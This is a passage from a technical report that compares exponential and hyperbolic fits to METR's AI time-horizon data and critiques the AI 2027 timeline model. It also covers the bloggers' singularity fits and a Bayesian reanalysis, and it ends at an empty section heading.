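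Roodman tested whether errors in the ancient data could change his result. He scaled output down by a factor of up to 2.7, with the largest change at the earliest dates, and then scaled it up in the same way. The estimate of $p$ stayed between 0.49 and 0.62. This is good evidence that the long-run acceleration is real, but it doesn't answer Garfinkel's objection, because the test moves all the early figures in the same direction. Errors in the figures for individual dates, such as AD 1, could change the shape of the path between dates, and so whether it looks like a smooth curve or a few jumps.

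As Christiano says, removing the disputed figures mostly returns each side to its prior, so it doesn't settle the argument in favour of the jumps either. His case then rests on the simplicity of the hyperbola and on the period since 1500, which includes both the best evidence for acceleration and the recent slowdown that the hyperbola fails to predict.

### What carries over to a short record

Von Foerster and colleagues estimated their exponent with an error of 1%, far more precisely than METR's data could allow, and their population forecast still failed. A precise exponent is useful for forecasting only if the process that produced it continues, and this applies to AI trends too. The failed forecast is no evidence that AI progress will slow, however, because the fall in birth rates has no direct counterpart in AI.

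The population record covers two thousand years but less than half as many doublings as the six-year AI record in the earlier example. The AI record is harder to use because its data are more scattered. World population in 2010, more than forty years after its growth rate peaked, was 38% below the 1960 curve. That is a large gap for data that usually fall within 7% of the curve. With the scatter assumed earlier for AI time horizons, a factor of about 1.6, a single observation that far below the curve would not be unusual.

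AI forecasters can test a hyperbolic fit sooner than demographers could. At 2.1% a year, population takes 33 years to double, so it took decades for the 1960 curve to be visibly wrong. A time horizon that doubles every few months could depart from a hyperbola by the same proportion within a year or so, although forecasters would need results from several models to distinguish the departure from noise.

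Early data on AI capabilities are also easier to improve than early data on world population. Researchers who still have access to an old model such as GPT-2 can test it again on better tasks, but they cannot go back and count the world's population in AD 1.

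## AI 2027: a forecast in which each doubling takes 10% less time

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. A turning point in the story is the arrival of a "superhuman coder" in early 2027. This AI can do any coding task that a leading developer's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast, and is cheap enough to run 30 copies for every engineer. The dates come partly from a simulation in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025). Its simpler method extends METR's time-horizon trend until it reaches the horizon a superhuman coder would need. A more complicated method, which Lifland trusts more, starts from a benchmark of research-engineering tasks and adds estimates for the remaining gaps. It uses the same growth curves over a shorter range, so the effect of choosing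 a particular curve is easier to see in the simpler method.

### The 10% rule

The simulation starts from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success, METR's figure for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months. Lifland and Jurkovic chose 4.5 months as a compromise between METR's seven-month doubling time for 2019 to 2025 and the 3.5 months METR found for models since 2024.

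Lifland and Jurkovic then allowed for three kinds of growth. Lifland put a 45% probability on exponential growth, and Jurkovic put 50%. Both put 10% on a slowdown in which each doubling takes 10% longer than the last. They put the rest, 45% for Lifland and 40% for Jurkovic, on growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. This third curve is a hyperbola with $\alpha = 0.1$, or $p \approx 0.15$.

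If the first doubling takes $T_0$, then $n$ doublings take

$$t = T_0\left[1 + (1-\alpha) + \dots + (1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right] = \frac{T_0}{\alpha}\left[1 - (1-\alpha)^n\right].$$

Solving for $n$ and substituting it into $H = H_0 \cdot 2^n$ gives the horizon at any time:

$$H(t) = H_0\left(1 - \frac{\alpha t}{T_0}\right)^{\ln 2/\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

Lifland and Jurkovic described the rule only in words. The formula comes from *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the power is about −6.6, so the horizon becomes infinite when the term in brackets reaches zero, at $t = T_0/\alpha$. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, this happens 45 months after the start, around the end of 2028. When titotal used the formula to calculate the horizon in 2030, the result was a complex number.

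Neither the starting horizon nor the target appears in $T_0/\alpha$. Lifland's median estimate for the target was ten years of working time (20,000 hours), because he expected METR's tasks to be easier than real work in several ways, but Jurkovic's was a month and a half (240 hours). The table shows how many months each curve takes to reach these targets from a starting horizon of 15 minutes, before any other adjustment.

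| Shrink rate | 240 hours | 20,000 hours | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 73 | never |
| 5% | 36 | 51 | 90 |
| 10% | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 20% | 20 | 22 | 22.5 |

Reaching Lifland's higher target takes 29 months longer on an exponential trend, eight months longer if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and two months longer if each takes 20% less. Under strong acceleration, the forecast date therefore depends little on how capable a superhuman coder must be.

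### Starting from 15 nanoseconds

The Reddit user mambo-12345 tested how much the starting point matters by cutting it from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. According to titotal, the simulation's most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035.

The new starting point is 36 doublings below the old one. At a constant 4.5 months each, those 36 doublings would take over 13 years. Under the 10% rule, they take the first 44 of the 45 months, and they delay Lifland's target by only eight months.

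The test lowered the horizon but kept the first doubling at 4.5 months, which produces a different hyperbola. On the original curve, the doubling time depends on the horizon, and at 15 nanoseconds a doubling takes about 16 years. So the test doesn't show that a hyperbola is the wrong curve for AI progress.

It does show a fault in how the simulation assigned probabilities. A program with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would be useless, and nobody would give it a 40% chance of being on a hyperbola that ends within four years. Lifland accepts this in a part of his and Jurkovic's appendix that he wrote alone, saying that anyone who greatly lowers the starting horizon should also lower the probability of super-exponential growth. The blogger thezvi, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, agreed that the simulation breaks when it starts that low, but thought this didn't undermine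 a forecast that always started at 15 minutes.

### Two curves through the same 11 points

The more serious difficulty is the choice of curve. Titotal fitted two super-exponential curves to METR's 11 data points, each with three adjustable parameters. One was the hyperbola, for which the best fit was a starting horizon of 9.5 minutes, a first doubling of 0.3855 years (4.6 months) and a shrink rate of 8.38%. The other, which he called "quadexp", is a quadratic in log capability:

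$$H(t) = 9.5 \text{ minutes} \times 2^{\,0.1t^2 + 2.17t}$$

Here $t$ is the number of years after the simulation starts in 2025. Titotal found that the two curves fit almost equally well. The values below follow from his parameters.

| Years from the start | Hyperbola | Quadexp |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.77 seconds | 0.83 seconds |
| −3 | 10.7 seconds | 11.7 seconds |
| 0 | 9.5 minutes | 9.5 minutes |
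| 1 | 66 minutes | 46 minutes |
| 2 | 14.5 hours | 4.2 hours |
| 3 | 680 hours | 27 hours |
| 4.6 | infinite | 690 hours |

Over the six years of data, the curves never differ by more than about 15%, far less than the error in a single METR horizon estimate. Before 2030, one curve reaches infinity while the other is at about four months of working time.

The two curves have nearly the same growth exponent in the past. The hyperbola has $p = 0.126$ throughout, while the curvature of quadexp corresponds to a $p$ of about 0.12 in the middle of the record and only 0.03 four years after the start. The fits differ in whether the exponent stays constant, and data from before 2025 contain very little information about that. A forecaster could not have used even a perfect estimate of $p$ for 2019 to 2025 to decide which column of the table to believe.

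Titotal's estimate of 0.126 for $p$ is also imprecise. With the scatter assumed earlier in this report, 11 models over six years give a standard error of about 0.08. The estimate is 1.6 standard errors from zero, so the data are compatible with a plain exponential too. The 10% rule is only a third of a standard error from his fit, so his refit is not evidence against a 10% shrink rate itself. His criticism that Lifland and Jurkovic chose the number without explaining why is still valid.

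Later measurements should separate the curves, but perhaps not soon. After one year they differ by a factor of 1.4, which is less than the typical scatter of a single model. After two years they differ by a factor of 3.4, but by then even quadexp has an 80% horizon above four hours. If 50% horizons are still at least four times as long as 80% horizons, as they were in 2025, they will exceed 16 hours on both curves, and METR's current tasks are not reliable beyond that point.

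Titotal also drew six curves, without endorsing any of them, that a forecaster could defend with a plausible story about which data points to ignore. They included a hyperbola with a 20% shrink rate, an exponential at the faster recent pace, METR's original exponential and a curve that levels off. The predicted arrival of a superhuman coder ranged from within a year to about ten years away, except on the curve that levels off, which never reaches that point.

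### A second source of acceleration

The 10% rule was meant to describe how task difficulty changes with task length. Lifland and Jurkovic made a separate assumption that AI would speed up AI research, and applied it to all three kinds of growth, including the one they called exponential.

In the simulation, a multiplier $V$ gives the speed of algorithmic progress compared with 2024. It starts at about 1.1. By the time a superhuman coder arrives it has reached 8.5 in Lifland's median estimate and 5.5 in Jurkovic's. If $x$ is the fraction of the distance already covered, the code used

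$$V = 1.1 \times \left(\frac{8.5}{1.1}\right)^{x}.$$

Lifland and Jurkovic attributed half of all progress to algorithms and half to growth in computing power. In their simulation, AI speeds up only the algorithmic half, so the overall speed is the average of $V$ and 1. At Lifland's target the average is 4.75, so a doubling that would have taken 4.5 months takes less than one month.

In the "exponential" case, $x$ rises linearly with the number of doublings, so $V$ is a power of the horizon $H$, just as the growth rate in hyperbolic growth is a power of the level. The half of progress that comes from computing power dilutes the effect, especially at the beginning. With the median parameters, the local growth exponent starts at about 0.1 and reaches 0.15 to 0.2 near the target. So the "exponential" case accelerates about as strongly as the 10% rule does without the research speed-up.

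The two effects compound. Titotal plotted Jurkovic's median curves with the speed-up included and found that the super-exponential curve didn't match METR's historical data at all. The "exponential" curve came closer but still wasn't a strong fit.

He then ran the speed-up equation backwards from 2025 (a "backcast"). The multiplier was about 0.6 in 2022, compared with about 1.1 in 2025, which implies that AI's own contribution made AI progress about two-thirds faster in three years. But Jurkovic estimated that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster. Titotal calculated that for the same equation to give a multiplier of 1 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025, the value for a superhuman coder would have to be 1.17, a very small speed-up.

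Thezvi accepted the calculation but questioned how much it mattered. He argued that an AI agent may be nearly useless to researchers until it passes some threshold and then quickly become valuable, so a small speed-up before 2025 could be followed by a large one. He added that the equation didn't reflect this pattern and needed changing.

In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic reported a bug in this part of the code. They had meant the excess over 1 to grow exponentially, from 0.1 to 7.5:

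$$V = 1 + 0.1 \times \left(\frac{7.5}{0.1}\right)^{x}$$

The intended formula gives 1.87 instead of 3.06 halfway to a superhuman coder. The bug had brought the median arrival date forward by about nine months. The intended formula also removes most of the mismatch that titotal found, because $V$ approaches 1 in the past instead of falling towards zero.

But the correction makes the acceleration harder to check against data. With Lifland's parameters, the local growth exponent in the "exponential" case now starts at about 0.02 and climbs to about 0.3. Data ending in 2025 would look almost perfectly straight on a logarithmic plot, whether or not growth sped up sharply afterward.

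Another problem is that horizon measurements alone can't distinguish the two sources of acceleration. Lifland and Jurkovic cited the shorter doubling times since 2024 in support of the 10% rule. If AI assistance had already caused part of that change, a forecast that adds the research speed-up on top may count the same evidence twice. Thezvi considered this objection and concluded that the forecast did not double-count.

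### What the authors conceded and changed

Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, another author of AI 2027, replied. They paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding errors and conceded several points.

One argument for super-exponential growth was based on release dates. Lifland and Jurkovic wrote that developers were taking less time to release finished models, and that correcting for this would make the trend accelerate more. They withdrew the argument after Titotal pointed out that shrinking delays make public releases improve faster than the underlying technology, so the correction should lower the estimated growth rate.

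They also apologised for a graph that AI 2027 had presented as its prediction. The caption said each doubling got 15% easier, but the simulation used 10%, and the curve did not come from any run of it. An early version of the graph left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, the two oldest models, which made the curve look like a better fit. They agreed that their text should have said the "exponential" case accelerates too.

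Lifland and Kokotajlo still considered a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 a serious possibility. They put the probability above 10% even with no super-exponential growth apart from the research speed-up, if one accepts the rest of the simulation. They saw no way to include all the important factors without relying on intuition for some of them, and described their model as the "least bad" available.

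The forecasters admitted that their choice of curve was "fairly arbitrary" and that ideally they would include uncertainty over the function itself. But Lifland found quadexp intuitively less plausible than the 10% rule, if growth is super-exponential at all. He gave no statistical argument for this, and the data could hardly have supplied one. His preference fits his wider view that the case for acceleration is strongest at very long horizons, where he expects further doublings to become easy. Under quadexp, each doubling at those horizons takes only slightly less time than the one before. The fit gives readers who don't share his view no reason to prefer the 10% rule.

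Lifland revised the simulation in May 2025, before titotal's critique appeared, and credited another critic, Peter Johnson, with suggesting or inspiring the changes. The revision made the shrink rate $\alpha$ uncertain instead of fixing it at 10%. It also replaced the single probability of super-exponential growth with one that rises with the horizon, so that only 25% of runs of the simpler method follow the hyperbola from the start. These and other changes moved that method's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to February 2029, and the upper end of its 80% interval from 2039 to 2052.

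Most of the delay came from a new treatment of diminishing returns in research, which added 13 months. The rising probability added five months, and the uncertainty on $\alpha$ added only one. This small shift doesn't necessarily contradict titotal's claim that $\alpha$ is among the most influential parameters, because the median is a poor measure of influence here. As the first table shows, halving $\alpha$ from 10% delays Lifland's target by 14 months, and doubling it brings the target forward by 15. Uncertainty in both directions therefore widens the forecast but barely moves its median.

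Titotal welcomed the uncertainty on $\alpha$ but objected to the delayed start of the hyperbola. He argued that if growth is still exponential today, the recent speed-up in METR's data is no longer evidence for the super-exponential curve. That leaves the forecast dependent on the argument that time horizons get easier to extend as tasks get longer. In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", and the AI Futures Project released a successor model.

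### How the forecast has done so far

On 12 February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded AI 2027's predictions for 2025. Progress on quantitative measures had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026).

The aggregate combines very different measures. One is how much AI speeds up research, and the scenario scored badly on it. In a comment on the newsletter Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that this was mostly because they had changed their minds about how large the speed-up had originally been. The grader also said that AI companies' revenue was ahead of the scenario.

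Progress at 65% of the predicted pace counts against the scenario's dates, but it is weak evidence about the growth exponent. If all progress took 1.5 times as long as predicted, each doubling would still be 10% shorter than the one before, and $p$ would be unchanged. Testing the 10% rule requires comparing successive doublings, and a single year contains too few of them. If a hyperbola and an exponential both start at 15 minutes with a 4.5-month doubling time, the hyperbola is only 21% higher after twelve months.

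## Two hyperbolas fitted to METR's data

Lifland and Jurkovic chose their shrink rate by judgement. Two bloggers instead fitted hyperbolas to METR's results, and both found signs of a singularity by the end of 2026. One withdrew the claim after a reader found a mistake in the code. The other measured capability on a different scale, and the acceleration was clear only on that scale.

### An unfair comparison

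In August 2025, shortly after METR published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5, a user of the forum LessWrong posted Valentin2026's *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates* (2025). The idea came from condensed-matter physics, where some quantities grow without limit as a system approaches a critical point. The curve was

$$H = \frac{C}{(t_S - t)^q}$$

where $t_S$ is the date of the singularity. This is the solution of the growth equation, with $q = 1/p$. Valentin2026 fixed $q$ at one value after another and fitted the rest. Even at $q = 1$, the mean squared error was only a third of the exponential's.

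Another user, gjm, read the published code and found that the comparison was unfair. The code fitted the hyperbola to the raw horizons and the exponential to their logarithms, then compared their errors on the raw horizons, so only the hyperbola had been fitted to minimise the error being compared. When gjm fitted both curves to the raw horizons, the total error was 0.107 for the exponential and 0.141 for the hyperbola with $q = 2$. Valentin2026 checked this, agreed, and wrote in a correction at the top of the post that the motivation still stands but has "so far no experimental confirmation."

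The choice between raw and logarithmic errors matters because METR's horizons range from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 137 minutes for GPT-5. The exponential that gjm fitted to the raw horizons doubles every 4.5 months and gives GPT-2 a horizon of about 0.05 seconds, a fortieth of METR's figure. On the raw scale, missing GPT-5's horizon by 10% would add about 180,000 times as much to the total squared error as this miss does.

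Logarithmic errors suit these data better because a horizon of any length is uncertain by roughly a factor of two in each direction. Using raw errors means assuming that GPT-2's 2-second horizon is uncertain by as many minutes as GPT-5's. This effectively excludes the oldest models, and without them the record is too short to show curvature. When gjm fitted the hyperbola to the logarithms, the exponential also fitted better than the hyperbola.

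But gjm's result doesn't rule out hyperbolic growth, because the comparison fixed the hyperbola's exponent at $p = 0.5$. A hyperbola approaches an exponential as $p$ approaches zero, so a hyperbola with a free exponent can always fit at least as well as an exponential. In Valentin2026's search, the error kept falling until $q$ reached 40, which corresponds to $p = 0.025$. Each doubling then takes only 1.7% less time than the last. With that exponent and the growth rate gjm found, the singularity would be about 22 years away.

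Valentin2026 set such high values of $q$ aside for two reasons. First, critical exponents in physics are usually close to 1. Second, the post took Jurkovic to have suggested that an AI that can do month-long tasks can do any cognitive task. If so, the singularity should come within a few months of that milestone, which limits $q$ to about 3. Jurkovic replied that he hadn't meant this. The fit itself favoured a nearly exponential curve, so the early singularity dates came from the limit on $q$.

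The fitted curves can be tested against METR's next results. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, and METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) gives the model's time horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The last column below is calculated from the published fits.

| Curve | $p$ | Singularity | Horizon on 24 November 2025 |
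|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola, $q = 1$ | 1 | 6 November 2025 | already infinite |
| Hyperbola, $q = 2$ | 0.5 | 6 May 2026 | 6.4 hours |
| Hyperbola, $q = 3$ | 0.33 | 15 November 2026 | 5.0 hours |
| Hyperbola, $q = 5$ | 0.2 | 11 December 2027 | 4.5 hours |
| gjm's exponential | 0 | never | 3.9 hours |

Only the $q = 1$ prediction falls outside METR's interval. The others are well inside it, although their singularity dates range from May 2026 to never. May 2026 has since passed without any AI being able to do tasks of unlimited length, so $q = 2$ has failed as well.

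In an appendix to their 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues had already fitted a straight line, a hyperbola and an exponential to the horizons, and only the exponential fitted well. Their hyperbola seems to have had two adjustable parameters, like the exponential, because they discuss curves with more parameters separately. If so, they fixed its exponent in advance, most likely at $p = 1$, in which case the poor fit is no evidence against $p = 0.1$.

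The curves they rejected for fear of overfitting included a double exponential, in which the logarithm of the horizon grows exponentially, and a curve that levels off. The double exponential includes the plain exponential as a special case, so it can't fit the data worse than the plain exponential does. The early part of the curve that levels off looks just like an exponential, so data from that part can't show when the levelling off will come.

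### A horizon relative to human reliability

METR measures how long a task can be before a model fails half the time. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* (2026) objects that people also fail more often on longer tasks, so a fixed 50% bar isn't a test of human-level ability. The post proposes defining a model's horizon as the longest task length up to which it succeeds more often than METR's baseliners, the professionals who attempted the same tasks.

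Let $h$ and $s$ be the 50% horizon and the steepness of a model's success curve, as before, and let $h_0$ and $s_0$ be the same quantities for the baseliners. The two curves cross at a task length $R$, given by

$$\ln R = \frac{s\ln h - s_0\ln h_0}{s - s_0}$$

GPT-5's 50% horizon was 137 minutes and the human baseliners' was 98 minutes, but GPT-5's success rate fell more steeply as tasks got longer. GPT-5 was more reliable than the baseliners on tasks of up to about 4.5 hours, which is its human-relative horizon.

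Measured this way, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. If both exponential trends continued, horizons would reach one month in December 2026 on the new scale and in November 2030 on METR's.

The post then tests whether a hyperbola fits better than an exponential, using the Akaike information criterion (AIC). The criterion is

$$\text{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln L$$

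where $k$ is the number of adjustable parameters and $L$ is the likelihood of the data under the best fit. Lower is better, so each extra parameter has to improve the log-likelihood by at least 1 to be worth including. The post uses a version with a larger penalty for small samples, which is important here because the hyperbola has three parameters and the exponential two. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1.

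| Scale | Exponential | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% horizon | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Human-relative horizon | 0.01 | 0.99 |

On METR's scale the two curves do almost equally well, which agrees with the Bayesian refit in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. On the human-relative scale the hyperbola does much better, but the weights compare only these two curves, and both could be wrong.

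The weights also leave out GPT-2 and GPT-3, because METR had assigned GPT-2 a score of zero on the longer tasks without running it, and had tested a substitute for GPT-3, which was no longer available. But the oldest models affect the curvature most. The post's author warns that the weights are quite sensitive to which models are included, and relies more on a theoretical argument.

That argument is that $R$ becomes infinite when $s$ falls to $s_0$, if the model is already better on short tasks. Models' success curves have been getting flatter, though with a lot of scatter, so they could match the human curve within a few years. This is a good reason to expect a singularity on the human-relative scale, but it doesn't lead to the hyperbola that the post fits. If the gap $s - s_0$ closes at a steady rate and the numerator stays the same, $\ln R$ follows a hyperbola, rather than $R$ itself.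 The growth exponent of $R$ is then $2/\ln R$, with $R$ in minutes, which is about 0.33 at seven hours and falls towards zero as $R$ grows.

The forecasts differ too. Extending the trend in steepness gives a date around 2029, with large error bars, while the fitted hyperbola gives 2 September 2026.

### How much depends on the baseliners

Kwa and colleagues don't trust the human success rates and consider the resulting human horizon artificially low. The baseliners' 50% horizon was about an hour and a half, even though METR paid them to spend up to eight hours on a task. The payment scheme encouraged them to guess or give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more.

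The post replies that imperfect human data are still a better standard than a fixed success rate with no known link to human performance. On METR's human curve, people would complete only about 3% of month-long tasks, so it is odd to demand 50% from a human-level AI. The post also recalculates the singularity date for hypothetical, stronger baseliners. If they succeeded on 50% of 16-hour tasks, instead of the 22% on METR's curve, the date would move from September to December 2026. At 80%, it would move to April 2027.

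The dates hardly change, but the horizons they are based on do. Claude Opus 4.5, which came out when the analysis was nearly finished, had a steepness of 0.40, compared with 0.38 for the baseliners and 0.58 for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Dividing by the small difference between Claude's steepness and the baseliners' gave it a human-relative horizon of 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years, compared with 440 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The two models are 30 doublings apart on this scale, but less than one doubling apart on METR's. With the baseliners who complete half of the 16-hour tasks, Claude's horizon drops to 35.9 minutes, slightly below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 39.4.

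The author says that nobody should take the 444 billion figure literally and that accurate projections need better human data, but still sees the result as support for a hyperbola. That is hard to accept because a change in the assumed human success rate can remove the jump entirely. A success curve as flat as that of poorly motivated contractors is also enough to put the best models more or less at the singularity on this scale by November 2025, when they still failed half the time on five-hour tasks.

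A commenter suggested that Claude's result came from surprisingly poor performance on some short tasks. Failing easy tasks flattens a model's success curve, and a flatter curve can lengthen the human-relative horizon. The author confirmed that Claude was somewhat less reliable than the GPT-5 models on short tasks, but said it still beat the baseliners on them.

### The exponent belongs to the scale

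The human-relative horizon is an extreme case, but any change of scale that isn't just a change of unit can alter the exponent. Suppose $H$ follows the growth equation and someone reports $G = H^k$ instead, with $k$ positive. Then

$$\frac{dG}{dt} = kH^{k-1}\cdot aH^{1+p} = ka\,G^{1+p/k}$$

so the exponent is now $p/k$. With $k = 2$, doublings that shrank by 10% now shrink by 5%. The AI systems, their release dates and the date of the singularity are all the same as before.

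Taking a logarithm also changes the shape of the curve, turning exponential growth into a straight line. A straight line has $p = -1$ in the growth equation, so the same data can show an exponential trend on one scale and a linear trend on another.

This also means that the same name can refer to different curves. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, fits its curves to the logarithm of METR's horizon, so its "exponential" is a double exponential in the horizon itself. Its "hyperbolic" curve is a hyperbola in the logarithm, like the one that follows from steadily flattening success curves, and differs from the hyperbola that Valentin2026 fitted.

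Kwa and colleagues found an actual example of a change of scale when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems from public code repositories. Between Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's o1, the horizon doubled 2.6 times on METR's own tasks and 5.9 times on SWE-bench. They suspect that SWE-bench's time estimates are too short for the easiest problems. Four problems rated at about 4 minutes took METR's contractors 33 minutes on average, while two rated at about two hours took roughly that long. Such short estimates stretch the bottom of the scale, which is similar to raising every horizon to the power 2.3 and would turn a $p$ of 0.15 into 0.07.

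### What a scale needs

Replacing minutes with hours multiplies every $H$ by the same number, which changes $a$ but not $p$. Timing different people also leaves $p$ unchanged if their speeds differ by the same factor on tasks of every length. On a handful of METR's internal software issues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. Timing the staff instead would change the exponent if that ratio rose or fell with task length.

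So the scale must have a fixed zero, and a doubling at the bottom must mean the same as a doubling at the top. Time meets both conditions, but METR's task lengths may not. METR measures them only from successful attempts, and people often failed the longer tasks more than half the time. Kwa and colleagues think they may have underestimated these lengths. Correcting any such error would stretch the top of the scale and bend the recent trend upwards.

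A forecaster who only wants to know when AI will complete month-long tasks can use any of these scales, as long as the curve and the target are converted together. But the exponent can measure how strongly AI progress feeds on itself only if each doubling on the scale speeds up research by the same factor, because in the growth equation a doubling of $H$ always multiplies the growth rate by $2^p$. Nobody has shown this for time horizons. METR notes that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation, and that working out the effect on research speed would require detailed records of how people spend their time when working with AI.

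## A Bayesian refit in which four curves fit equally well

The fits in the previous section hardly favoured either an exponential or a hyperbola on METR's own scale. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, found that four curves fit about equally well and calculated how far apart their forecasts are. The reanalysis fits the models' results on individual tasks and the trend together, rather than in two steps as METR does, so uncertainty about each model's horizon carries over into the trend.

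### Ability and difficulty

The method is item response theory, which comes from educational testing. Suppose 200 students sit a maths exam with 50 questions. The percentage each student gets right is an imperfect measure of ability, because it depends on how hard the chosen questions were. Item response theory estimates the students' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. In the version used here, the probability that model $m$ succeeds at task $i$ is

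$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\lambda_i(\theta_m - \delta_i)}}$$

where $\theta_m$ is the model's ability and $\delta_i$ is the task's difficulty. When they are equal, the model succeeds half the time. The task's discrimination, $\lambda_i$, sets how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. If ability exceeds difficulty by one unit, the success rate is 73% at a discrimination of 1 and 95% at a discrimination of 3.

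Ability on this scale has no natural unit, but METR's tasks come with human completion times, which can supply one. The reanalysis assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time $t_i$, plus a random amount for each task:

$$\delta_i = u + v\ln t_i + \varepsilon_i$$

A model's 50% horizon $h$ is the task length at which average difficulty equals the model's ability, so $\ln h = (\theta_m - u)/v$. Ability is therefore a linear function of the log horizon, and a steady rise in ability means exponential growth in the horizon.

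The random part of task difficulty was large. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for AI as a typical task 4.7 times as long. At two standard deviations, the factor is about 23. METR's method treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard.

A bend in the relation between time and difficulty would distort the growth exponent, but the reanalysis showed little sign of one. *BRIDGE* (2026), which applies the same kind of model to several benchmarks, also finds that difficulty is linear in log human time. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found is evidence against a linear relation, so the question is still open.

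### Four curves and one score

The reanalysis fitted four curves for ability against release date. Individual models could be above or below the curve.

| Curve for ability | Adjustable parameters | What the horizon does |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | grows exponentially |
| Quadratic | 3 | grows super-exponentially |
| Power of time | 3 | grows faster or slower than exponentially, depending on the power |
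| Saturating | 4 | levels off at a ceiling |

The main fit covers the models that METR tested on its January 2026 task suite, from OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-5.2 (December 2025). The linear curve gives a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1.

The author compared the curves using a score called ELPD-LOO (expected log pointwise predictive density with leave-one-out). For each observation, this method fits the model to all the others and takes the logarithm of the probability that the fit gives to the observation left out. The score is the sum of these logarithms. A result that was given a probability of 80% adds −0.22 and one that was given 50% adds −0.69, so higher totals are better. An extra parameter improves the score only if it helps predict results that the fit hasn't used.

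The four totals differ by at most about 6 points, which could be only about one standard error. A 6-point gap means that the best curve gave the results about 400 times the probability that the worst one did ($e^6 \approx 400$), but the gap is summed over some 3,400 combinations of 228 tasks and about 15 models, so it averages less than 0.002 for each. Each curve does better on some combinations and worse on others. If the difference between two curves varies across combinations with a standard deviation of just 0.1, the standard error of the total difference is 5.8 points. The author reports standard errors beside the scores and treats the four fits as equally good.

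The four curves also had the same Brier score, 0.067. This score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the result, so always predicting 50% would give 0.25.

Such a score did separate the candidates when Korenblit, a data science student who extended the reanalysis, compared three distributions for the variation in human completion times. The best scored 67 points better than the second and 122 better than the third.

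ELPD-LOO is not very sensitive to the trend, though. If the left-out observation is one model's result on one task, the model's results on the other tasks remain in the fit and largely determine its estimated ability, whichever curve describes the trend. METR had a similar problem when it compared formulas for the success curve, and it left out whole families of tasks because tasks in the same family are so alike that results on some would predict results on the others. Leaving out whole AI models, preferably the newest, would distinguish better between trends.

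The earlier formula for the standard error of $p$ still implies that a tie is likely. The record covers 33 months, or nearly eight doublings. With 15 models and the scatter assumed before, the standard error is about 0.12. The 10% rule's exponent of 0.15 would be little more than one standard error from zero.

### When the curves reach a month and 125 years

The reanalysis extended each curve to horizons of one month and 125 years. The longer horizon is a candidate threshold for the automated coder in the AI Futures Model. The table gives the mean date at which each curve reaches each horizon at 50% success, with the 95% credible interval (the range that contains 95% of the posterior probability).

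| Curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sept 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (July 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| Power of time | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | June 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |

The saturating curve almost never reaches either threshold. The mean dates from the linear and quadratic curves differ by 10 months for the one-month threshold and by 31 months for the 125-year threshold. The thresholds are 10.6 doublings apart, which take 46 months on the linear curve and 25 months on the quadratic.

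The quadratic's interval for 125 years is 44 months wide, compared with 28 for the linear curve. Its late end overlaps the linear forecast because the data are consistent with a quadratic that has very little curvature. Each interval also holds only if its curve is the right one. A forecaster who is unsure which curve to use has to combine the forecasts, and the data barely help in choosing the weights.

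The "month" in these results seems to be a calendar month of about 730 hours. At 4.3 months per doubling, METR's revised horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 would reach METR's working month of 167 hours by September 2027, before the linear interval begins. Using working time would make the linear dates about nine months earlier.

The post's other main claim is about 80% horizons. On a task of average difficulty for its length, the reanalysis gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet an 80% horizon of 21 minutes. On a task chosen at random from those of the same length, the figure is 0.8 minutes, because hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. METR had published a figure of about 15 minutes. The author originally took METR's figure to be for tasks of average difficulty, but withdrew that interpretation after objections from METR's side.

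Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, did his own Bayesian fit and got 80% horizons for recent models about twice as long as METR's. He suspects that the reanalysis overstated the spread in difficulty by treating rough estimates of human time as measurements. The dispute matters less for forecasting than the size of the gap suggests, because lowering every horizon by the same factor leaves the curvature unchanged. Moving from average to random tasks delays the 125-year date by 10 to 12 months on the accelerating curves and 20 months on the linear one.

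### The date that did not move

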